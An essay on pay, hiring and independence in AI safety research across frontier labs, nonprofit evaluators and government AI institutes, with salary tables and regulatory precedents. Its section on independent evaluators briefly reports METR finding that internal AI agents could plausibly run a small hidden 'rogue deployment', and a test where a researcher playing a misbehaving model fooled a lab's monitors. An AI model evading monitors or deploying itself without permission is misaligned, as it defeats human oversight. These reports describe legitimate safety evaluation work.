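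Pay could still affect these decisions even if no one mentions it in a resignation letter. A person with millions in vested shares can afford to resign on principle, while a new recruit with the same doubts may wait for the next vesting date. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article about Robinson's resignation, quotes a reader's joke that people find their moral compass once their grandchildren no longer need to work. It also quotes readers who want anyone leaving an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold.

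What Robinson owns doesn't affect whether his argument about trial and error is sound. But if people who resign disclosed what they own, it would help to measure how much pay keeps people from leaving, especially if they also said how much they gave up in unvested shares. These disclosures would still leave out everyone who stays for the money, since they don't write resignation letters.

### Whether safety researchers should work in labs

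In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind today's AI, appealed to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He accepted that people inside labs have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that labs' safety efforts aren't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that they sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

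Bengio also admitted that he once played down the risks of AI, believing what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. Someone who loves their work and also has several million dollars in unvested shares has even more reason to find the lab's plans convincing. Bengio has an interest too, because he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that needs staff. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work in the same month, so he could at least point to jobs outside the labs.

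One argument for working inside a lab is that outside researchers often see a model only when it is nearly finished, too late to change how the lab trains it. Labs also have the most computing power, although Jan Leike's experience at OpenAI shows that a safety team may not get much of it.

Staff can also influence what a lab does. Curi describes a small group of scarce, very highly paid researchers challenging executives and shaping policy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including an auditing bill in California. If so, competition for staff has raised researchers' bargaining power as well as their pay. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety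 and accept regulation to keep their best people.

This evidence is suggestive, but there are other explanations. OpenAI says its policy follows from what it sees in its own technology, and Curi notes that executives were also responding to a political backlash. The researchers with the most leverage are those rivals most want to hire, and these researchers don't necessarily work on safety.

Anthropic's prospectus gives a better idea of how much influence staff have. More than 1,000 lab employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company will let outside evaluators work within it but will adopt the petition's other proposals only if the whole industry does. He also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself. Employees have some formal power because they and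 the founders can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, but using that power to slow the company down would go against their own financial interests.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the race can be slowed. Coxon told Time that many colleagues had accepted that it would go on regardless, and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. If they are right, a careful person inside a lab makes the outcome a little better. Bengio rejects the assumption that the race can't be stopped, and thinks capable people who act on it are helping to keep the race going.

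The two sides also disagree about the tradeoff that Irving found uncomfortable: labs' safety work reduces danger but also speeds up AI development. People who stay believe that the reduction in danger usually outweighs the speedup. Bengio's argument holds only if the speedup is large enough to cancel much of the benefit.

Whether a safety researcher should leave a lab also depends on who would replace her. Suppose she reduces risk by ten arbitrary units a year at the lab and would manage only six outside it, where she would have less access. If her replacement would manage eight, her departure would mean two fewer units inside the lab and six more outside, so she should leave even though she is more productive inside. If the replacement would manage only three, her departure would mean seven fewer units inside and six more outside, so she should stay.

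Bengio's appeal is to everyone who prioritises safety, and replacements would get worse as more people left. A lab could probably replace the first few easily, but by the fiftieth it might have to leave jobs empty or fill them with people who cared less about the risks. A mass departure would be worth that loss if it forced the labs to slow down or persuaded governments to intervene. If the labs carried on at the same speed, the departures could leave the most powerful models in the hands of less careful people. One person's resignation would have much less effect either way, so the right choice for an individual may not be the right policy for the group.

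The choice also depends on how much a researcher could achieve after leaving. If outsiders could examine unreleased models and how labs train them, the researcher in the example might reduce risk by nine units outside instead of six, and leaving would be better even with the weaker replacement. For some researchers, then, better access for outside evaluators would do more than a higher salary to make leaving worthwhile.

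## Independent evaluators and nonprofit research groups

A few outside evaluators can already study unreleased models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also describes a test in which a METR researcher, working inside Anthropic, played a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, although monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

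Few people know enough about how labs train and monitor their models to do this work, and the labs want to employ them too.

### Pay, staff and funding

METR has raised its salaries quickly. An advertisement still online in April 2025 offered $158,000 to $276,000 a year. By March 2026, its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* advertisement offered $250,000 to $450,000. In June, METR (2026) listed $285,548 to $503,116 for technical staff, over 80% more than the first range at both ends. The jobs may not be identical, so the raise for any one researcher could be smaller. METR also says it might pay exceptional researchers much more than the stated range.

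Apollo Research, an evaluator with offices in London and San Francisco, pays less than Anthropic. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists an Apollo job researching AI control in London at £136,000 to £258,000. Anthropic's February 2026 advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London*, offered £250,000 to £270,000, so the top of Apollo's range is close to the bottom of Anthropic's. Principles of Intelligence, a smaller research group, offers £100,000 to £250,000 for interpretability research.

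| Employer | Job | Place | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Technical staff | Berkeley | $286,000–$503,000 |
| METR | Security engineer | Berkeley | $328,000–$579,000 |
| Apollo Research | Control research | San Francisco | $204,000–$385,000 |
| Apollo Research | Control research | London | £136,000–£258,000 |
| Principles of Intelligence | Interpretability research | Remote | £100,000–£250,000 |
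| Anthropic | Alignment science | London | £250,000–£270,000, plus shares |

METR's best-paid job in the table is in security. According to the *Platform Engineer, Application Security* advertisement, METR runs early versions of unreleased models on its systems and expects growing pressure from people who want labs' confidential information. An evaluator that wants access to this information therefore has to pay for security staff as well as researchers.

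METR lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy team. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an AI-written summary of METR's finances, puts its 2025 revenue at $13.6 million and its operating budget at $8.2 million. METR's *November 2025 progress report* said that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Its funding has since grown a great deal, with donors committing around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates* page.

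If a researcher costs $600,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, $71 million would pay for 39 researchers for three years. METR also has to pay for computing and other staff, but money is probably less of an obstacle than it was when Barnes wrote that fundraising was holding back recruitment.

### What a lab's shares add

The midpoint of METR's pay range for technical staff is about $394,000, which is 7% below the midpoint for Anthropic's alignment science job and 10% below that for OpenAI's agent safety job. METR's claim to compete with the top labs is close to true for cash pay.

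Shares greatly change the comparison. Suppose a lab offers a researcher $425,000 a year plus $1.6 million of shares that vest evenly over four years, and METR offers $394,000 a year. The table shows the yearly difference in pay at several share prices, assuming the price changes soon after the offer and then stays the same.

| Share price | Lab's salary and shares, per year | METR's salary | Difference |
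|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | $625,000 | $394,000 | $231,000 |
| Stays the same | $825,000 | $394,000 | $431,000 |
| Doubles | $1,225,000 | $394,000 | $831,000 |
| Rises fivefold | $2,425,000 | $394,000 | $2,031,000 |

If the lab's share price stays the same, a researcher who chooses METR gives up 52% of the lab's offer. That is more than twice the pay cut Stern found among biologists who wanted to publish. METR could close the $31,000 salary gap fairly easily, but closing the rest of the gap would more than double its payroll.

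Anthropic's stock market listing has probably made it harder for independent groups to compete for researchers. A cautious applicant to a private lab may value its shares at much less than their official price, because staff can seldom sell them and the company might fail before they get the chance. Once staff can sell listed shares freely, those shares are nearly as good as cash on the day they vest.

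Apollo is a partial exception, because it has its own shares. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with investors and a stated public mission. Effective Altruism's job board lists one Apollo post that includes equity. Whether equity helps Apollo much in hiring depends on how applicants rate the prospects of a young company selling safety tools, compared with those of a frontier lab.

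### Moves in both directions

Some researchers have accepted lower offers. Joe Benton left Anthropic and Josh Engels left Google, both for METR. In November 2026, another group of researchers announced that they had left Google DeepMind to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit that studies how people and AI can work together to supervise AI systems (announcement on Simplify's *Coefficient Giving* page).

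Evaluators' staff also join labs. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had earlier worked at Apollo Research.

These cases don't show which way most people are moving. The press is more likely to report on a researcher who gives up a fortune to work for a nonprofit than on one who leaves a nonprofit for a lab, a move that usually appears only on LinkedIn. Counting well-known moves will therefore tend to exaggerate the flow towards evaluators. In a team of about 30, a few unreported departures a year would be enough to outnumber the reported arrivals.

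METR reports that between March and June 2026 it hired researchers from top PhD programmes, gave permanent jobs to some of its contractors, and recruited a chief operating officer and a nonprofit founder. This suggests that former lab staff are not its main source of recruits. An evaluator that hires new PhDs competes with labs for people who have no lab shares to give up, but it may lose the same people four years later, after training them.

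Evaluators could settle the question of net flow by publishing each year, without names, how many technical staff joined and left and what kind of employer each came from or went to. Labs could do the same for their safety teams, though they have less reason to.

### How philanthropy changes the competition

Geoffrey Irving moved from the labs to AISI in 2024 and has since left to found Resolution, an alignment nonprofit formerly called Sequent. Resolution argued in its launch statement that labs' experiments are unlikely to show in advance that training a superintelligent system will turn out well. It hopes to provide stronger grounds for confidence by combining mathematical theory with experiments, and wants AI to do much of the research. It accepts that all its projects could fail.

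Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution says it pays well above what universities and nonprofits normally offer, but will not match the shares that labs offer.

Money on this scale lets a nonprofit hire a whole team at once. If Resolution spent a third of the base grant on computing, and each employee cost $600,000 a year, the rest would pay for 40 people for three years. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* grant was $2.2 million, which at the same cost per employee would pay for one person for less than four years.

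A larger team may also attract people whom a higher salary alone would not. A theorist who joins a group of three has few colleagues to learn from and may lose the job if one grant ends. Resolution can offer more colleagues and enough computing power for medium-sized experiments. It also works on theory, which has less commercial value than most safety research, so labs may offer less money to the people Resolution most wants to hire.

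The benefit to safety depends on where Resolution's hires come from. If 40 researchers leave universities or product teams, the field gains 40 people. If they leave METR, Apollo or AISI, the field gains only the difference between their old work and their new work, and their former employers have 40 vacancies to fill. Making part of the grant depend on hiring encourages Resolution to recruit quickly, and people who already do similar work are the quickest to recruit.

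Coefficient Giving could also bid against itself if the groups it funds compete for the same researchers. It gave Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, $36 million in November 2025, and Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists a $22.7 million grant from it in October 2026. Suppose the groups it funds employ 200 researchers at $400,000 each, and competition among them raises salaries by 10%. The extra $8 million a year would add no researchers unless the higher pay kept some from joining labs or attracted new people to the field. It would probably have some effect of this kind, since it would narrow the gap with lab salaries.

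### Donations from people who own lab shares

Much future funding may come from the labs' own staff and founders. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the Anthropic and OpenAI share offerings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would amount to $37 billion, four or five times the Gates Foundation's annual spending.

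Ransohoff made the estimate in May 2026, before Anthropic's shares had a market price, and most of the money will go to other causes. But if only 1% of the annual spending went to technical safety research, and each researcher cost $1 million a year including computing, it would pay for 370 people, compared with about 600 in the whole field in 2025. With that much funding available, finding enough experienced researchers would be harder than funding them.

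Coefficient Giving is likely to handle part of this money. Most of the money it has given away came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, but its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reported that money from other donors had more than doubled in a year, to over $200 million. Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, rejected the idea that it is "the Anthropic Foundation".

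An evaluator has a conflict of interest when its funding depends on the share price of a company it evaluates. Suppose an Anthropic employee has promised an evaluator $10 million in shares, to be given in two years. If the evaluator finds a serious danger in Anthropic's newest model and the share price falls by 20% as a result, the promised shares are worth $2 million less. The donor could also take offence and give the money to someone else. Even after promising to give the shares away, the donor still has an interest in their price, since a higher price means more money for the causes the donor cares about.

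METR has become stricter about such gifts. In the fundraising appeal, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from lab employees if these made up less than half its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. METR now refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. That is a real sacrifice, because those employees have so much to give. But former employees can still own millions of dollars in shares, and a ban on gifts from current staff would not remove their interest in the share price.

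Lab wealth is a better source of money for outside work that other people can check than for work that depends on trusting someone's judgement. If a theorist at Resolution proves that a training method is safe, or that it isn't, other people can check the proof, whoever paid for it. But when an evaluator reports that a company's monitoring is "adequate", the public has to trust the evaluator's judgement. If donors with lab shares paid for the checkable work, other donors could concentrate on the work that depends on trust.

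### Depending on the companies they judge

Even without money from lab staff, evaluators depend on labs for access. METR needed internal models and unpublished information for its findings about rogue deployments, and the companies could have withheld both. A company that dislikes an evaluator's report can give it less access next time or invite a gentler evaluator.

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but Apollo Research does. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price, as auditors do in other industries. It refuses payment that depends on the result, and it doesn't take grants or investments from those companies outside its contracts.

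Apollo's approach helps with recruitment because the money to pay evaluators grows with demand for evaluations. But a customer who pays for one evaluation can decline to buy the next. Apollo also sells tools for monitoring AI agents, and it is looking first for customers at the frontier of building or using such agents. Some of them could be companies whose models it evaluates. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved board seats for directors independent of the company and its funders. The first such director was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit terms.

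Evaluators are now spending longer inside the labs. One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (November 2026), Apollo Research reported that six evaluators spent four months looking at how OpenAI trains, tests and internally uses its models.

An evaluator who spends four months in a lab's office learns things no one could learn from outside. The lab's managers also see the evaluator's work closely enough to judge whether to hire them. An evaluator who hopes for an offer may write a milder report, or a harsher one to show their skill. The "regulatory schooling" explanation that New York Fed researchers favoured for banks suggests the harsher report is possible, but nobody has tested either effect for AI evaluators.

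### Rules that could protect independence

A cooling-off period could stop evaluators from joining a lab until a year after they assess it. If 30% of METR's recruits would otherwise move to a lab after three years and earn $431,000 a year more there, a year's delay would cost the average recruit 30% of $431,000, or about $129,000. To make up for it, METR would have to pay roughly $43,000 a year more over the three years, an increase of 11% on a salary of $394,000.

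If the rule restricted moves only to labs a researcher had assessed, someone who had studied one company could still join its rivals. But METR's risk report covered four of the main potential employers, so even this narrow rule would close off much of the job market to people who worked on the report. METR could not easily impose such a rule itself because most agreements that restrict where people work next are unenforceable in California, so a legislature would probably have to create it.

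A year-long cooling-off period for people coming from labs would do more harm. Barnes argued that METR needs staff who know current lab practice, and new recruits' knowledge would be a year out of date. Few people would spend a year without suitable work to qualify for a job that pays less. A better rule would let new recruits explain how their old company works but bar them from writing conclusions about it for a year. If five of METR's 25 listed technical staff had come from one lab, the other 20 could still judge that lab, with the five advising them.

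Requiring evaluators to sell their lab shares would address the conflict more directly, since someone with no shares loses nothing if the price falls. Jacob Coxon, for example, who resigned from Anthropic two months before any shares would have vested, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation.

Most people with valuable experience have stayed at a lab long enough to own shares, and some of them can't sell. Anthropic's lock-up limits sales for now, and staff of private labs may need the company's permission. A rule that recruits must sell before starting work would exclude these people. It would also put off anyone who expects the price to rise, because someone who sells $2 million of shares that later double misses out on another $2 million. Owning shares is also most likely to bias the judgement of people who expect the price to rise, so the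 rule would exclude some of the people it should.

Apollo instead bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. An evaluator could also require staff to sell their shares as soon as they can. Together, these rules would exclude almost nobody at the outset, and the conflicts would shrink as lock-ups ended.

Pooled funding would not reduce the number of people evaluators could hire. In a pooled fund, many donors contribute and the fund's managers decide who receives the money, so an evaluator can criticise a company without having to fear offending one donor. METR already receives money from two such funds. But a pool offers little protection if most of its donors own shares in the same company, because a fall in the share price would reduce all their gifts at once. It would be safer if no more than, say, a fifth of the pool's money came from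 people with a stake in any one lab.

### Who will carry out the Illinois audits?

The law may soon also create demand for evaluators. In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

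Evaluators are not yet ready to do this routinely. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* advertisement concedes that its evaluations don't yet have the "scale, reliability, and speed" for a formal role in regulation. The number of people required can be estimated as

N = D × E × (M / 12) × (1 + s) / f

where *D* is the number of developers, *E* is the number of evaluators on each audit and *M* is how many months an audit takes. For each evaluator there are *s* support staff, such as engineers and managers, and *f* is the share of the year that staff spend on audits rather than on research or other work.

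The middle case below uses the size and length of Apollo's pilot at OpenAI. All the other inputs are guesses, including that there is one support worker for every two evaluators and that everyone spends half the year on audits, so the results are only illustrative.

| Case | Developers | Evaluators per audit | Months | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 5 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Middle | 8 | 6 | 4 | 48 |
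| Deep | 10 | 12 | 6 | 180 |

Existing evaluators could supply eight people. Forty-eight would be nearly twice the number of technical staff METR lists, and 180 would be almost a third of everyone in technical safety research in 2025. If all eight audits in the middle case took place in the same four months, they would need 72 people at once.

The content of the audits matters even more. Plenty of accountants and lawyers could check whether a company followed its own published procedures, but only people with research skills could judge whether a model is hiding its abilities or whether its monitors would catch it. If auditors may choose the easier check, companies will probably buy it, and the law will do little to help evaluators recruit.

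Deep audits would still be cheap for the developers. In the middle case, the work takes 24 people working full time, which would cost $14.4 million a year at $600,000 each, or $1.8 million per developer. The law gives developers a reason to pay for outside scrutiny that they might otherwise do without. Evaluators could then raise salaries using income from their work instead of donations. But if each developer chooses its own auditor, evaluators will compete to be chosen, and a reputation for finding problems could lose them customers. A public body that assigned auditors and collected the fees would avoid this, provided it employed people who could tell a good audit from a bad one.

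## Government AI institutes

A public body that assigns auditors or tests AI models itself needs staff who could earn several times as much at an AI lab, but it usually has to hire them under the same pay rules as other civil servants.

### How the UK raises technical pay

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) works around those rules by adding a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary for a person's level. Its *Expression of Interest* page for research on controlling future AI agents gives a range of £65,000 to £145,000 for most technical offers. The allowance makes up 39% to 50% of the total. AISI pays it with the rest of the salary and tells applicants that they can spend it however they like.

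| Level | Total salary | Base | Allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,613 |

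AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary to each person's pension and nothing on the allowance. It doesn't explain why, but one obvious reason is the long-term cost. The main civil service pension pays an income for life based on pensionable pay, so if the allowance counted, taxpayers in the 2070s would still be paying for the government's competition with AI labs in the 2020s.

A Level 5 researcher on £110,000 receives a pension contribution of £17,851, but would receive £31,867 if the whole salary were pensionable. In the main civil service scheme, each year of work adds 2.32% of pensionable pay to a person's annual pension, which is £1,430 for this researcher instead of £2,552. After three years at AISI, the researcher's pension would be nearly £3,400 a year lower than if the whole salary counted, before adjusting for inflation.

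The allowance also absorbs ordinary civil service pay rises. An AI Security Institute advertisement with a deadline in June 2026 listed the same totals as the later page but lower base salaries. At Level 5, the base has since risen by £3,580 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount. A new recruit therefore gets about £1,000 more in pension contributions but no more cash. If the institute keeps the totals fixed, inflation will gradually widen the pay gap with the labs.

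The pay gap is already large. AISI expected to hire at Level 4 for its June post, which involved research on whether tests of AI stay trustworthy. Anthropic's London advertisement for alignment research offered £250,000 to £270,000 plus shares. Anthropic may want more experience, but a researcher qualified for both jobs would earn about 65% less at AISI, even ignoring the shares. Apollo Research's London job on AI control starts at £136,000, more than AISI pays anyone below Level 7.

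AISI has nonetheless recruited more than 100 technical staff, about four times as many as METR lists. Geoffrey Irving's *Reflections on AISI* (2026) gives some idea of how. Irving left DeepMind for AISI expecting to set research aside and advise on policy, because safety research seemed to need a lab's models and computing power. Irving now calls this "a bad take". Some experiments work best inside a lab, but Irving thinks labs' safety teams have settled on a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly through groupthink, and that outsiders can try others. For example, when AISI began studying AI control, no developer had control defences in place, so AISI's researchers had to build simulated ones and attack those. OpenAI and Anthropic have since installed monitors of this kind.

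Irving also found that the bureaucracy eased over time, because teams that produced results gained more freedom. The essay is also an appeal for someone to take over Irving's job, so it probably presents AISI favorably.

### Departures and burnout at AISI

AISI lost several of its most senior people in 2026, and none gave pay as the reason. Irving, the chief scientist, left for family reasons and moved back to the San Francisco Bay Area to found Resolution, while continuing to advise AISI. Jade Leung was AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September because of "personal circumstances", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. AISI's careers page also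 lists Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as a former research director, but gives no date or reason for his departure.

The top management also changed. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont had come from GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, to replace Oliver Ilott. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August, and Henry de Zoete, a longstanding government adviser who had helped set up the institute, became director (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026).

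Official announcements seldom mention money, so these reasons don't rule out pay as a factor. But neither Irving nor Leung went to a frontier lab, and both still advise AISI, so their departures look different from the usual case of a company outbidding the state. Pay may still affect AISI's ability to replace them, because labs would also want to hire any suitable successor. In October, AISI was inviting expressions of interest from possible research directors.

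Several AISI employees have taken leave or sought professional counselling because of mental health problems, according to a September 2026 Financial Times report relayed by the Korean newspaper ETNews. Four people familiar with the matter blamed intense periods of testing before each new model's release, along with alarm at how quickly AI was improving and spreading. The report gives no total, so it can't show whether burnout is more common at AISI than at a lab. If the testing schedule is the cause, higher salaries would help mainly by letting AISI hire enough people to share the work. But labs decide when to release models, and an institute that depends on them for early access has little power to ask for more time.

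AISI's other constraint is security vetting. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but some posts need clearance, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, or ten for the highest level. An American researcher could join AISI and still be unable to work on its most sensitive projects.

### The federal pay cap

Most American civil servants are on the General Schedule, a pay scale of 15 grades with supplements for expensive cities. Salary and supplement together can't exceed the salary for level IV of a separate scale for senior officials, which is $197,200 in 2026. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, uses broad pay bands instead of the 15 grades but has much the same ceiling.

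New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the cap in total pay (about $394,000 at the 2026 figure), and senior researchers receive at least five times the cap (about $986,000), according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. The federation is arguing for a new laboratory, but job advertisements support its comparison. Anthropic's range for alignment research starts at $350,000 before shares, which is 77% above the most that CAISI could normally pay. The range for technical staff at METR, a nonprofit, starts 45% above that maximum.

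Owning shares can also limit what researchers do in government, because federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their finances, with an exemption for very small holdings. A former Anthropic researcher who still owned Anthropic shares couldn't help CAISI test Anthropic's models, which might be the work they knew best. They could sell the shares, and federal officials who sell to avoid a conflict can postpone the tax on their gains. But lock-ups and private labs' restrictions on sales could delay this, as they could for an evaluator's recruits.

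### Four days in charge of CAISI

Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic since December 2024 according to his LinkedIn profile, became director of CAISI in April 2026 and held the job for four days. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, cites a Washington Post report that the White House forced him out after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. The company had told the Pentagon that it could not use Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

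Burns knew how a frontier lab works and was willing to accept a government salary, and his departure from CAISI had nothing to do with pay. If the Post's account is right, he lost the job because of the same experience that qualified him for it. AISI, by contrast, has given senior posts to former lab staff such as Irving and Leung, the former head of OpenAI's governance team.

The dismissal may also put off other candidates. Suppose a researcher leaves a lab one year into a four-year grant of $1.6 million in shares. She gives up $1.2 million in unvested shares, and would earn about $3,000 for four working days at the federal pay cap. Even a small chance of being dismissed the same way would matter to someone with that much to lose, and doing the job well wouldn't protect her from it.

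Chris Fall, who succeeded Burns, had a more conventional background for a federal official. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He left in July after three months. Johnson reported in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the Commerce Department had confirmed the departure without explaining it, and that Axios's sources said Fall had resigned. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

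In August, House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published a letter from Ro Khanna, their senior member, demanding an explanation. Khanna first writes that Fall resigned, but then cites reports that the White House "abruptly ousted" both directors. He also cites reports that officials had prevented CAISI from publishing some of its assessments of models. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration, but if these reports are accurate, they weaken one of the main attractions of a public job. A researcher who takes a lower salary in order to publish may lose that benefit if officials can suppress the results.

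Federal jobs have also become less secure. The Biden administration planned to hire more than 500 technology specialists between September 2024 and September 2025. In February 2025, the Trump administration planned to dismiss 497 NIST employees still on probation, according to *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025). Probationary staff are mostly recent recruits, and CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, was about a year old. Frazier expected the planned dismissals to make AI experts hesitate to work for the government.

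A government that makes its jobs less secure is in effect cutting their pay. Suppose a researcher earning $190,000 has a one-in-five chance of being dismissed in the first year and would need six months to find another job. The expected loss is $19,000, or 10% of the salary.

The UK has faced the opposite question of whether someone can hold a public post while working for Anthropic. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at the company while intending to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote that this created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether some conflicts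 are too serious to manage by having Clifford sit out particular decisions. These are reasonable questions about a current employer, but past employment is a weaker reason to exclude someone, particularly if they have sold their shares.

The EU AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for the most capable models, has hired technology specialists as contract agents. Their salaries follow EU-wide grades, so the office has little room to raise an offer for an exceptional candidate.

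### When banks outbid their regulators

Financial regulation is the closest precedent for this competition. Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef's *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (2012) traces pay in finance from 1909 to 2006. Until 1990, people in finance earned about as much as equally educated people elsewhere. By 2006, they earned 50% more on average, and top executives in finance earned 250% more than those in other industries. Riskier earnings could explain about half of the increase in the average premium. A regulator whose salaries kept up with the general economy from 1990 to 2006 would therefore have fallen far behind the banks.

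By then, Congress had freed bank regulators from the standard pay scale. In 1989, after hundreds of American mortgage lenders had failed, it passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA). The law let agencies such as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation set their own salaries. It also required them to keep their pay comparable so that they would not outbid one another for the same examiners. Banks fund much of this pay through fees and insurance premiums, so the agencies do not have to ask Congress for the money.

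The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, stayed on the ordinary pay scale longer. Congress's auditors reported in *Human Capital Challenges Require Management Attention* (2001) that about a third of the SEC's staff had left between 1998 and 2000. Congress gave the SEC similar freedom over pay in 2002, and turnover fell. But private employers were also hiring fewer people after the technology boom ended, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from higher pay.

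Better pay does not seem to have solved the banking agencies' retention problem. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi followed the careers of federal and state regulators through published CVs in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), the research behind the New York Fed's "regulatory schooling" explanation. More regulators left for private jobs during booms, as Bond and Glode's model predicts. Regulators also stayed for shorter periods over time, especially the better educated ones. Many of the regulators studied worked for agencies that FIRREA had freed from the standard pay scale. Retention might have been worse on ordinary pay, but the special scales did not keep up with what banks could offer.

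The evidence on enforcement is more reassuring. Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators left, and even more joined, when enforcement was intense. If regulators earned jobs at banks by being lenient, we would expect more of them to leave when enforcement was weak. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues studied 336 SEC lawyers and 284 cases of alleged accounting misconduct in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They found that the prospect of a private job generally went with tougher enforcement, which lets lawyers show their skill to employers. The exception was Washington, where they found some signs of lawyers currying favour with future employers.

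How an agency structures its pay may also matter. In *Incentivizing Financial Regulators* (2021), Joseph Kalmenovitz found that SEC enforcement staff were more active when they had more to gain from promotion. An AI institute should be careful about copying this, because enforcement cases are easy to count and, in Bénabou and Tirole's model, rewarding countable work can backfire.

In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster found that financial firms' measured risk fell in the quarter after they hired a former regulator. This suggests that firms hire regulators for their expertise and then use it. However, a bank that has already decided to become more cautious might hire a regulator as part of that plan, in which case its risk would have fallen anyway.

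If the same holds in AI, an AISI researcher who joins a lab may make that lab safer, which would offset some of the public's loss. But CAISI lacks the legal powers of bank regulators, so it relies much more on having employees who are good enough for labs to value their findings.

### Four ways to compete

Governments can pay specialists more, borrow them, hire them for short periods, or employ them through a separate laboratory. Except for the laboratory's, the costs below are for a hypothetical American institute with 100 technical staff, all earning the federal pay cap of $197,200. They exclude benefits and overheads.

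| Remedy | Extra cost per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Special pay scale averaging $394,000 | $20 million | Still can't match labs' shares |
| Borrowing 20 of the staff from nonprofits | Up to $4 million | Takes people from other evaluators |
| Two-year terms for everyone | $3 million in lost working time | People leave soon after learning the job |
| Federally funded laboratory | From a few tens of millions to $130 million or more | Slow to set up, and officials must be expert enough to oversee it |

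A special pay scale is the simplest remedy. Average pay of $394,000 would match the middle of METR's range. In the earlier example of a lab offering $825,000 in salary and shares, a researcher who chose the government would then give up 52% of the lab's offer instead of 76%. That is still a lot to give up, but more people would do it. However, the raise would be much larger than the one in the Mexican experiment, so that study's reassuring results may not apply.

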